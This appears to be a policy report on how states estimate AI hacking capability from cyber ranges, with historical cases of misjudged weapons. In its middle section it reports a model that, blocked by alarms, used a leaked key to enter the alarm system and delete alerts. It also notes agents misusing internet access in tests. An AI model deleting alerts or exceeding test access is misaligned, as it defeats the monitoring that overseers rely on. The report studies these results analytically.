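Evaluators can build harder tests, but that is slow work, and models may beat a new range as quickly as they beat Zero Energy. Models are further from beating Irregular's tests of real software and hardware. Between Sol and Astra, success rose from 14% to 63% on the "Easy" challenges, from 15% to 30% on "Medium" and from 17% to 39% on "Hard". Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. That may be chance, but it suggests that Irregular's labels are only a rough guide to what an AI finds difficult, so the zero on "Elite" gives little idea of how close models are to succeeding there.

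### From a test range to a defended network

A state can just as easily overestimate what it could achieve. A success on a cyber range sets a lower bound on what the model can do on that range, but the state may achieve less in an operation against a real target, which may have defences that the range lacked.

AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because nobody was defending the test networks.

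Zero Energy was a much harder target, but it still had no security team, so the result does not show whether the agents could have avoided detection, kept their access or done real damage. Zorz lists other differences from a real company. The goal was narrow, the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and the network had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. The absence of users and old systems could have made the task harder, since both give an intruder more ways in.

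An exercise with human attackers shows how much an attack's success can depend on the defenders. The US cybersecurity agency CISA sent its red team, staff who attack an organisation with its permission, against two critical infrastructure organisations at the same time and with the same methods. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), the team took over the whole Windows domain in both and reached the systems each organisation had named as most sensitive. A range that scored only the takeover would have recorded two identical successes. But staff at one organisation caught the first malicious file and took affected machines offline within 2 to 20 minutes. Staff at the other never responded, and the red team read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed. A state that needs to stay hidden for months would have failed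 at the first organisation, but the result at the second would have been close to ideal.

Testers have begun to put defenders into their ranges. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) found that AI attackers succeeded in 41% to 100% of attempts on ranges without defenders, depending on the scenario. The study then added AI agents that watch for intruders, strengthen the network and respond to attacks, to compare the same attacker with and without opposition. Such tests are more realistic, but their results also go out of date in a new way, because a better model may improve the defender as well as the attacker. A state would therefore have to guess which model its target will be using.

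Even a test with good defenders would measure only part of an operation. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that researchers often treat success on a task as direct evidence of danger, without asking whether attackers would use the ability or how much it would help them. Their best example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or gain access. Studies showed that language models write convincing phishing emails, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Writing the emails was probably not what had limited attackers. The AI-driven attacks of 2026 have since weakened the paper's case for doubting real-world use, but its point about bottlenecks still applies to states. A better hacking agent may add little if the hard part is getting access to an isolated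 network or knowing which machine controls the turbines.

Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of breaking through a network's technical defences, a 40% chance of then staying unnoticed for long enough, and a 70% chance of achieving its purpose if it does. With these invented figures, the whole operation has about a 27% chance of success. A range without defenders measures only the first figure, and raising that figure to 100% would increase the operation's chance of success only to 28%.

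Epoch AI's review found a similar gap between benchmarks and practice. Many of the exploit benchmarks on which Mythos Preview scored highly give the model a description of the flaw, and one of them, ExploitGym, also turns off standard protections. In a real attack, someone has to find the flaw first, and Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at that. In May, after Anthropic had given selected companies access to the model, the number of serious flaws discovered across 21 organisations was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A state that ran a similar campaign could easily credit the model with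 results that were due to the money spent.

Ranges may also understate what an agent could do in the field. The agents on Zero Energy had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI used to allow internet access in some tests for this reason, but tightened its controls after agents misused it. In a two-week trial, AISI staff also used several models to search a defended system, a staging copy of AISI's own research platform. The models found several real faults, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Because the staff had full permission to search their own system, the trial shows that the models can find such faults, but not that they could exploit them unnoticed.

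CSIS notes that safe tests cannot fully reproduce military systems, classified networks or real crises, which are the conditions a state would most want to know about. Officials planning an offensive cyber operation could start from Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs, lower their estimate because the test had no defenders, and raise it to account for better tools and skilled operators. But nobody has measured how large either adjustment should be for their target, so they may pass up an operation that would have worked or order one that fails.

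## What do AI developers know that government cyber agencies do not?

Officials need to know about both the model and the target to estimate from a test score how the model would perform against a real target. The company that trained the model knows most about it, while the agency planning the operation knows most about the target. Both have reasons not to share what they know. Even if they shared everything, they would still need to run a test together to answer some questions.

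### What each side knows

A frontier developer has models that no outsider has used, including early checkpoints and versions without safeguards. It can also see how customers use its released models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model released in February, describes a monitor that examines users' prompts, the agent's tool use and its output for signs of dangerous hacking. Logs from this kind of monitoring can show which methods work on real systems.

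Developers also learn from failed runs what a model needs to succeed. In one of OpenAI's simulated networks, the agent had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy and work out how to attack it. Earlier models succeeded only when the testers gave them certain memory addresses. A tester who withheld the addresses would have seen only failures and not known how close the models were to succeeding. GPT-5.3-Codex then completed the whole task without help.

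An intelligence agency knows which foreign networks matter, what software runs on them and who monitors them. It may also hold stolen passwords, know of undisclosed software flaws and have people inside the target organisation. Its operators have tradecraft, the practical skill of getting in and staying hidden, which they rarely write down for outsiders.

Suppose a developer has measured how often its agent completes an operation against three kinds of network, and an agency wants to use the agent against a foreign ministry. The figures are invented.

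| Network's defences | Agent's success rate (known to the developer) | Chance that the ministry's network is like this (known to the agency) |
|---|---|---|
| Old software, nobody watching | 90% | 10% |
| Current software, nobody watching | 50% | 10% |
| Current software, staff always watching | 5% | 80% |

The agent's overall chance is each success rate multiplied by the chance of meeting that kind of network, added together:

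(0.90 × 0.10) + (0.50 × 0.10) + (0.05 × 0.80) = 0.18

So the operation has an 18% chance of success. A developer that thought the three kinds of network were equally likely would estimate 48%, and an agency that didn't know the success rates could only guess.

Sharing the two columns solves this problem only because someone has already measured everything in them. Suppose the agency also knows of a flaw in the software that the ministry's staff use to spot intruders, and that the agent would succeed against a watched network 60% of the time if it used this flaw. Its overall chance of success would then be 62%. The developer doesn't know about the flaw, and neither side can know the 60% figure until someone gives the agent the flaw and measures how often it succeeds.

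An agency could hardly run that test on a developer's ordinary service, because the company's monitoring might reveal the flaw and the target. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, has started to work on this problem with US Cyber Command, which runs military cyber operations. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, citing Politico, reported that the two had formed a joint task force to assess how to run commercial models safely on their most highly classified networks. On those networks, an agency could give an agent its secrets without the developer watching. But the developer's engineers would not see the agent's failures either, and they might be best able to explain them.

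### Developers are unsure too

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI defines a High model as one that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". The company applied the label because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's main hacking tests, so it could no longer rule out that the model had this ability. It did not have "definitive evidence" of the ability, and it considered good results on these tests necessary for the High level but not sufficient.

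On OpenAI's cyber range, the model solved 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI counted a scenario as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so this result does not mean that 80% of attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds in only 10% of attempts would pass such a test about 81% of the time. An operator who has one chance would want to know the success rate per attempt.

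The model also surprised its testers in a scenario about evading detection. It set off too many alarms, and the range stopped it from finishing. The model then found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log file, used it to get into the alarm system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. Once the testers fixed the mistake, the model failed the scenario.

The developer had full access to the same model and help from Irregular, a specialist company, but Irregular's tests gave mixed results. The model scored 86% on simulated network attacks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 100% for the general-purpose GPT-5.2 Thinking. It did slightly worse than both older models at finding and exploiting flaws, and all three scored 52% or 53% on evasion. It solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage operations. Irregular had run the older models with a different scaffold,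 which may explain part of the difference in scores.

OpenAI's decision was sensible for a company choosing safeguards, because overestimating the model inconveniences some customers, while underestimating it may help a serious attack. A commander has more to lose from an overestimate, which can lead to a failed operation. The commander needs to know the minimum the model can do, but OpenAI's "High" label describes what it might be able to do. An official who treats the label as a measurement will probably expect too much.

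Developers also keep learning about a model after launch. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April. In late July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using the model had found a way to significantly weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and had improved attacks on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. The researchers may have had these results some time before publishing, but a government that had tested the model for a month before launch could easily have missed them.

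### Reasons to overstate, understate or withhold

OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped to sell shares to the public soon. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), they were trying to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous. An impressive hacking result helps persuade investors because it shows that the model is powerful, but it also makes governments harder to reassure.

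Reporting an alarming capability can also cost a company sales. In June the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic, citing national security, three days after the company released its Fable 5 model to the public. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* reported that Anthropic said it had to suspend Fable 5 and the restricted model Mythos 5 for all customers to comply. Other developers could reasonably conclude that such reports are risky. That gives them a motive to understate what their models can do, though it does not show that any of them has done so.

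A developer may also refuse to help with offensive operations. Anthropic declined to relax some of its restrictions on military use, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. An agency preparing an attack might therefore have no help from the engineers who know best how to elicit Claude's abilities.

Agencies have their own reasons not to share information with developers. An agency that tells a developer which network it wants to enter reveals a target, and one that shares an undisclosed flaw may lose the use of it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave around 150 organisations in more than 15 countries early access to Mythos, largely so that they could find and fix their own weaknesses. An agency that told Anthropic about an unpatched flaw would be confiding in a company that was helping the software's owners look for such flaws.

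Agencies can exaggerate as well, since a dramatic result may help them get money, authority or access to more models. They may also play a result down to calm the public or conceal an offensive tool. Officials can't correct for this by assuming that every claim is exaggerated, because the same source may have reasons to exaggerate one month and to play things down the next.

### How the US government finds out

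In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies training the largest AI models to report their training plans, security measures for model weights and safety test results to the US Commerce Department. The initial threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any public model was then known to have used. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order would have given officials the companies' own test results, which depended on how well the companies had drawn out their models' capabilities. The government needed access to the models to check those results.

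That access came through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024 and later renegotiated, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) traces the institute to Biden's 2023 order. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

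CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part through a task force called TRAINS. In principle, this nearly combines the developers' knowledge of their models with the agencies' knowledge of targets and methods. How much of that knowledge the agencies have revealed in the tests is not public.

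Access across the rest of the government was uneven. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had blacklisted Anthropic. The civilian cybersecurity agency CISA had been briefed on the model but had no access to it, so its officials had to rely on what Anthropic told them.

In June, Trump gave the NSA the leading role through Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up two things:

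- A classified process to measure the hacking ability of AI models and set a threshold for "covered frontier models". The NSA's director decides which models meet it, after consulting other officials.
- A voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

The order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence for new models. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of access, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Companies can decline to hand over a model but cannot stop the NSA from labelling it. Access also comes with conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property and use, so permission to test a model may not extend to using it in an operation.

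The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Some secrecy is justified, because a developer that knew the test questions could train on them, deliberately or not, which would make the scores less informative. But secrecy also stops developers from correcting the agencies' mistakes. When GPT-5.3-Codex gave up or asked for hints in Irregular's tests, the testers restarted it and made it continue. A team that didn't know to do this would have underestimated the model. An OpenAI engineer could quickly spot the error in the records of the runs, but only if the NSA shared them with OpenAI.

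A week after the order, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. In August, Representative Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department to explain reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing its assessments and that the White House had removed two CAISI directors. NIST has since published work on Chinese models, so the pause was not permanent.

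Officials can still read CAISI's results internally during a pause in publication, but errors become harder to find. When AISI described the misconfigured router in its Zero Energy test, anyone could take the fault into account. If a classified test has a similar fault, only the few people cleared to see the test can notice it.

The NSA could also lose access to a model it was already using. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reported that the June export controls had cut off some NSA analysts, though they might still be able to use earlier versions. Until the administration lifted the restrictions, any results the affected teams had obtained with Mythos 5 described a capability they no longer had.

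The White House agreed the details of the voluntary arrangement with leading developers in August, but did not publish them. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reported that officials wanted models as close to launch as possible rather than early checkpoints. Officials would therefore see each model late and learn little about what was coming next. Nolan also reported that a company's own staff might have only limited access to a model during the review. This would protect the model but could slow the work of the people who know it best.

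Later that month, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* pointed out that "access" could mean using a company's service, running a copy inside a government system or getting a model to test the security of classified networks. The NSA would learn very different amounts from each. Using a company's service could show it how the model performs under that company's safeguards and monitoring. With its own copy, it could test the model with its own tools and secrets, and perhaps train it further if the contract allowed.

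The same article cited a New York Times report that the NSA was already using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. If so, the NSA has begun to combine the model with its own knowledge of foreign targets, and may know far more about its AI capability than public tests suggest. But the report does not establish that the NSA has used the model to get into those networks and stay there.

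### Senator Warner's account

One result from inside the NSA did reach the public, but in a form that is very hard to use. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing on 11 June that General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, had told him Mythos needed only hours to get into "almost all of our classified systems". The Economist quoted the remark, and social media users turned it into a claim that AI had hacked the NSA.

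Straight Arrow reported that the NSA's own red teams had used Mythos to look for weaknesses in the agency's classified networks, so there had been no outside attack. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, warned against reading the quotation literally. He thought the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions". He also posted that an American official had told him Warner had misunderstood Rudd.

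Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of models before release, and a dramatic example helped his case. The official had an obvious reason to play down the claim that the country's secret networks were easy to enter. Neither account included the test results. Judging the claim would require knowing how many systems the red teams attacked, what access and passwords they started with, how much people helped the model, and whether defenders were allowed to respond. "Hours" could mean that Mythos found its own way in from outside, or that skilled staff who already knew the network used it to speed up the last few steps.

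The story is decent evidence that Mythos was useful to the NSA's red teams. It is much weaker evidence of what the NSA could do to a foreign network, where its staff would have no permission, no inside knowledge and no second chance if they set off an alarm. It also shows how easily the conditions of a test can get lost before the result reaches politicians. Warner had better access to intelligence than almost anyone else in Congress, and he heard about the result from the head of the agency. If he misunderstood it, a minister with less time and a shorter briefing could too.

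### The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models in "recent months", researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they had existed all along. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

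An intelligence service can use a weakness in cryptography offensively. Depending on the algorithm, the service might be able to read protected messages or impersonate a trusted system. Two US companies may therefore have held the basis for an offensive capability for some time without the country's cyber agencies knowing. The companies wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they are withholding the exact dates, along with their methods, so the length of that period is uncertain.

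The NSA might have found the same weaknesses years earlier and kept quiet, but the public evidence suggests otherwise. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) quoted Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, as saying that the discovery was "new" and "valid". This is not conclusive, because Whitehouse may not have known everything the NSA knew and would have been unlikely to reveal it if he had.

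After the government learned of the weaknesses, its agencies gave different impressions of how serious they were. On 2 December, the NSA warned of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office jointly announced that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true if the weaknesses mattered for secret networks but took too much effort to exploit for ordinary crime. Whitehouse suggested something similar when he said that the threat would remain "the domain of national security". But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the mixed messages had left even security experts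 struggling to judge the danger.

A state that wanted to exploit the weaknesses would still have a lot to find out, including how much computing an attack needs and which of its targets use the affected algorithms. It would also have limited time, because Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, and Whitehouse said that such cryptography already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. Both companies are also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models against this kind of work, so an agency using those models might be unable to repeat what the companies' researchers did.

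This case is also evidence against the most cynical view of developers, because they told the government about a finding that could alarm customers and invite new controls. It does not show how they would handle a less clear result, such as an agent that sometimes passes a hard test. An expert can check a mathematical weakness, but if a capability appears in only one run out of twenty, a company can much more easily decide that there is nothing to report.

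### Britain, China and states without a frontier developer

Britain has no company at the level of OpenAI or Anthropic, but it has made up for much of that through AISI. According to another Axios *Scoop* (2026), the NSA's British counterparts had access to Mythos through the institute. AISI also gets models with fewer safeguards, and in July it tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with some of their main cyber filters turned off. Because AISI publishes many of its results and their flaws, outsiders can judge its methods better than the NSA's.

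This access depends on decisions in the United States. The June export controls also cut AISI off from Mythos, although it was testing Mythos 5 by July. Britain learned of the cryptographic discovery from its American partner through classified channels. GCHQ may know its own targets as well as the NSA does, but it can't count on having the newest model to test against them.

China's position is different because its leading developers have released the weights of strong models. A Chinese intelligence agency can run such a model on its own computers and train it on secret data without telling the developer. A 2017 law also requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, which gives the government more formal power over developers than Executive Order 14409 gives the US government. But a government that orders a company to hand over a model may still not learn the most that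 model can do, because the company may not know either.

Published weights let foreign governments run the same tests. AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a simulated company network. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June. Foreign testers can therefore learn a lot about the models China has released, but not about any its companies have withheld.

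A state without a frontier developer can choose between these two kinds of model. A rented American model is more capable, but its developer controls the safeguards, sees the usage and can cut off access. Kimi K3 is weaker, but once the state has downloaded it, nobody can take it away, and the state can test it privately against copies of its real targets. The state might therefore estimate more accurately what it could do with Kimi K3 than with the stronger American model. It would still lack the experience of the people who trained Kimi K3, so a poor result might only mean that its engineers had not yet learned how to use the model.

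## What happened when states relied on weapons they had not fully tested?

States relied on partly tested weapons long before they had AI. The five cases below show how a state can misjudge its own strength and how long the mistake can last. They are well known mostly because something went wrong or someone objected, so they are poor evidence of how often such mistakes happen.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

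When the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941, its newest submarine torpedo was the Mark 14. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the Navy's weapons, believed the torpedo was ready for combat. The Bureau especially trusted its secret Mark 6 exploder, which was designed to detect the change a steel hull makes in the earth's magnetic field and set off the warhead beneath the ship, where there was no armour. If the torpedo hit the hull instead, a firing pin would set off the warhead.

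The Navy had done little testing because torpedoes were expensive and the exploder was secret. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, the Navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target before the war, though Japan tested its own extensively against target ships. *Torpedoes*, a chapter by Rowland and Boyd in the Bureau's official history, records that a torpedo with the magnetic exploder sank an old submarine in 1926 and that the Navy made no further destructive tests of the exploder before the war. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* describes another live shot, which passed under the target without exploding. One success in two tries is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

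The torpedo had three serious faults, and each one hid the next. First, it ran about 10 feet deeper than its crew had set it. Engineers at the Newport naval station, which built and tested torpedoes, missed this for years. The torpedo measured its depth from water pressure, and so did the recorder that Newport put inside to check it. Both took their readings where the pressure was misleading, so they were wrong in the same way. Newport sometimes fired torpedoes through nets, which indicated a different depth, but it trusted the recorder. Practice torpedoes also carried a lighter head so that crews could recover them, which hid the effect of the heavier live warhead. During exercises, crews set their torpedoes to pass under the target ship, and nobody checked how far under they went.

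Once crews corrected the depth, the torpedoes ran close enough to their targets for the magnetic exploder to respond, but it often went off too early. Submariners thought this happened to about 10% of their torpedoes, while the Bureau thought it was no more than 2%. Through a periscope, an early explosion could look like a hit. The Navy then switched off the magnetic feature, which left crews dependent on the contact trigger. A square hit could jam that trigger's firing pin, so even a perfectly aimed torpedo might not explode.

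The Bureau had received warnings before the war. In 1938, half the torpedoes fired in one destroyer exercise off California malfunctioned, and many came up with mud on their heads, but the Bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance. Tests at Newport in October 1941 suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but according to the Naval Submarine League, nobody told the submarine commands. The Bureau did not confirm the 10-foot error until 1 August 1942, after the fleet had run its own net tests. Admiral Nimitz ordered his ships to disable the magnetic feature on 24 July 1943, although NavWeaps, a naval reference site, dates the order to June. The Navy fixed the contact trigger that September, and by January 1944, about two years after Pearl Harbor, the torpedoes were performing well.

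Bad combat data had delayed the discovery that torpedoes were failing on contact. In mid-1943, a report from the Pacific submarine command listed only nine contact failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes fired. Then the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a Japanese tanker. Its crew claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvos produced explosions. The captain took his last torpedo home for inspection, and test teams in Hawaii and Chesapeake Bay soon reproduced the fault.

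Nobody knows how many ships escaped because of the Mark 14 torpedo's faults. In April 1943, the submarine *Tunney* fired all ten of its tubes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from short range and hit nothing. But the Mark 14 was still useful. *Torpedoes* maintains that it got better results than British or German torpedoes even before the depth correction.

### The W47 warhead

From 1960, American submarines carried Polaris nuclear missiles armed with the W47 warhead. The warhead's designers at the Livermore laboratory in California were confident it would work, although they had been unable to test one important part of it.

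When the United States paused nuclear testing in 1958, the Livermore laboratory had not managed to make the W47 warhead "one-point safe", meaning that an accident that set off its explosive at a single point couldn't cause a nuclear explosion. Livermore couldn't test a safer design until the pause ended in 1961, so it added a mechanical safety device that had to move out of the way when the crew armed the warhead.

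Corrosion stopped the device from moving fully in many of the W47 warheads that staff sampled, according to *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987). The laboratory concluded that a large share of all W47s would fail to explode, and that the problem was getting worse as they aged. Writers often quote failure rates of 50% to 75%, but the Livermore report gives no percentage.

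A successful test had done little to reveal the problem. In May 1962, the submarine *Ethan Allen* fired a Polaris missile with a live W47 warhead, which exploded at its full design yield of about 600 kilotons. But technicians had modified that warhead beforehand, so the result was weak evidence about the unmodified warheads on patrol. Livermore eventually had to replace the primary, the fission bomb that sets off the rest of the warhead, and run another nuclear test to check the new one.

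For some years, the United States relied on a deterrent that was weaker than its leaders believed, though probably still strong. A Polaris submarine carried 16 missiles. If each warhead had a 75% chance of being a dud, four would have worked on average, and the chance that all 16 would fail was about 1%, assuming the failures were independent.

Other American weapons besides the W47 had unexpected faults. A third of the designs that entered the stockpile after 1958 needed further nuclear tests to resolve problems, and in three-quarters of those cases a nuclear test had revealed the problem. The experts had thought every one of these weapons adequately tested when it entered service. Los Alamos scientists had to change the explosive in the W52, a missile warhead, during the testing pause, and relied on calculations and non-nuclear experiments. They were so confident in the result that they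 did not test the warhead as soon as the pause ended. When they did test it, after it had entered service, it produced only a fraction of the expected yield.

Miller and his co-authors wanted nuclear testing to continue, and their choice of examples supported that case. Members of Congress had asked Ray Kidder, a physicist at the same laboratory, for a separate opinion. In *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, he concluded that this history had "little if any relevance" to the reliability of the 1987 stockpile. Both views are reasonable, because the early failures show how badly experts can misjudge a new design, while Kidder was considering mature designs that had already been tested many times.

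### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a thermonuclear device called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, and the safety plans depended on that estimate, but the device produced 15 megatons.

No earlier test could have corrected the estimate, because Bravo was the first American thermonuclear test to use lithium deuteride, a solid fuel. The designers counted on one form of lithium, lithium-6, to produce tritium, which then fuses and releases energy. They treated the more common lithium-7 as almost inert. But very fast neutrons also split lithium-7 and make tritium, so the lithium-7 supplied fuel that the designers had left out of their calculation.

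This error became apparent instantly, but radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the declared danger zone. All 23 of its crew fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. The Americans took about two days to evacuate the people of Rongelap, one of the worst-affected atolls.

Just over five weeks later, a device called Koon failed in the opposite direction. Its designers, from another laboratory, expected about 1 megaton and thought the yield might be anywhere from 0.33 to 3.5. It produced 0.11 megatons, below even that tenfold range, because neutrons from the first stage had heated the second too early, which the designers had not allowed for.

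### Missile accuracy over the North Pole

By the 1970s, American war planners assumed that a missile could fly about 6,000 miles and land close enough to a Soviet missile silo to destroy it. Their evidence came from test flights from California to Kwajalein, in the Marshall Islands. In a war, the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic, a route the United States could not test without firing missiles toward the Soviet Union.

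A missile's accuracy depends on two kinds of error. Scatter is how far apart the warheads land, and bias is how far the centre of the scatter is from the target. Engineers can measure the bias on a test route and adjust the guidance system to remove it. But on another route the missile meets different gravity, winds and air density, so the bias may return. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised the White House, told The New York Review of Books in 1980 that the bias had changed with every new missile or route and that nobody had ever calculated it beforehand.

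Officially, half of all Minuteman III warheads would land within 200 yards of their target. The same article cites a rough estimate that a strong jet stream alone could push a warhead about 355 yards off course. If the guidance system did not correct for the wind and the scatter followed a normal distribution, only about 10% of the warheads would land within 200 yards.

On 4 March 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told senators in a secret hearing that the United States could never know "what degrees of accuracy would be achieved in the real world". He added that with any loss of accuracy, the ability to destroy Soviet missiles "goes to the dogs very quickly". According to official figures, two Minuteman III warheads had a 91% chance of destroying a silo, which implies about 70% for each one. An attack on 1,000 silos with two warheads each would leave about 90 intact. If the real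 chance per warhead were half as high, about 420 would survive, far too many for a country hoping to escape retaliation.

Schlesinger drew the reassuring conclusion that neither side could be confident of a successful first strike. But he did not give up on accuracy, and the OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, lists improvements to the Minuteman III's accuracy among the programmes in development during his time in office. Others thought the doubts were exaggerated. Colonel Alan MacLaren of the Air Force told the magazine that gravity and the atmosphere were unimportant "if we have done our homework right". The missiles have never been used in war, so the question remains open. The magazine argued that the belief in accuracy was costing the United States money, because fear of equally precise Soviet missiles had helped to justify the MX, a new American missile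 with an official cost of $34 billion.

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) describes a pattern from MacKenzie's earlier history of missile guidance, *Inventing Accuracy*. The people who produce the knowledge, such as guidance engineers, have moderate doubts because they know the assumptions behind the figures. People who depend on the technology but did not help to measure it, such as commanders and planners, are the most certain. Opponents doubt it most. In the missile debate, they included bomber supporters such as Barry Goldwater, who questioned the missiles' accuracy in his 1964 presidential campaign. On a graph of the three groups in this order, uncertainty dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough.

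The pattern is rough, and the torpedo case contradicts it. The Bureau and its engineers were confident in the Mark 14, while the submariners who depended on it became its harshest critics. This is probably because submariners saw torpedoes fail, whereas nobody in a missile command had ever fired a missile at the Soviet Union. The engineers at Livermore and Los Alamos were also too sure of the W47 and W52 warheads. People close to the work seem more doubtful only if they have seen evidence that conflicts with their calculations.

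### Iraq before 2003

In 2002, some senior Iraqi officials did not know whether their own country had chemical or biological weapons. The Iraqi Perspectives Project, a study for the US military by Kevin Woods and colleagues, drew on captured documents and interviews with former officials. It reported that even within Saddam Hussein's ruling circle, some people still believed the weapons existed.

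These officials had no safe way to check, because the regime kept such programmes secret from most of its members and asking too many questions was dangerous. A general whose troops had no chemical weapons could easily assume that another unit had them.

The weapons had been gone for more than a decade. The American-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded in its final report that Iraq's capability was "essentially destroyed in 1991" (quoted in emptywheel's *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness Saddam Hussein*, 2009). According to the same report, Saddam surprised his generals in December 2002, three months before the invasion, by telling them they would have to fight without such weapons, and morale fell.

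Ali Hassan al-Majid, a senior member of the regime, recalled that Saddam refused to remove all doubt about his weapons because Israel might then feel free to attack. The survey group thought that fear of Iran was the main reason he wanted to rebuild the weapons later. The ambiguity may have helped deter both countries, but it also helped convince Washington that he was hiding an arsenal. The WMD Commission, which investigated the American intelligence failure, recorded the argument that analysts could hardly have concluded otherwise, given his past use of such weapons and his obstruction of inspectors. Saddam also badly misjudged the danger. *United Nations Bound*, the notes to a chapter of former Pentagon official Douglas Feith's memoir *War and Decision*, cites the Woods study's finding that he had persuaded himself the Americans would not march on Baghdad.

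Much of this account comes from prisoners, who had reasons to blame Saddam or claim ignorance, but the general picture is plausible. This case differs from the other four because the Iraqi generals could have learned the truth without a test, from the few people who already knew it.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Direction of the error | How long it lasted | Who found or raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
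| Mark 14 | Overestimate | About two years of war | Submarine crews |
| W47 | Overestimate | Some years after deployment in 1960 | Staff sampling the stockpile |
| Castle Bravo | Underestimate | Until the explosion | The test itself |
| Polar missile routes | Unknown | Never settled | Scientists and a defence secretary |
| Iraq | Overestimate by some officials | Until at least December 2002 | Saddam told his generals |

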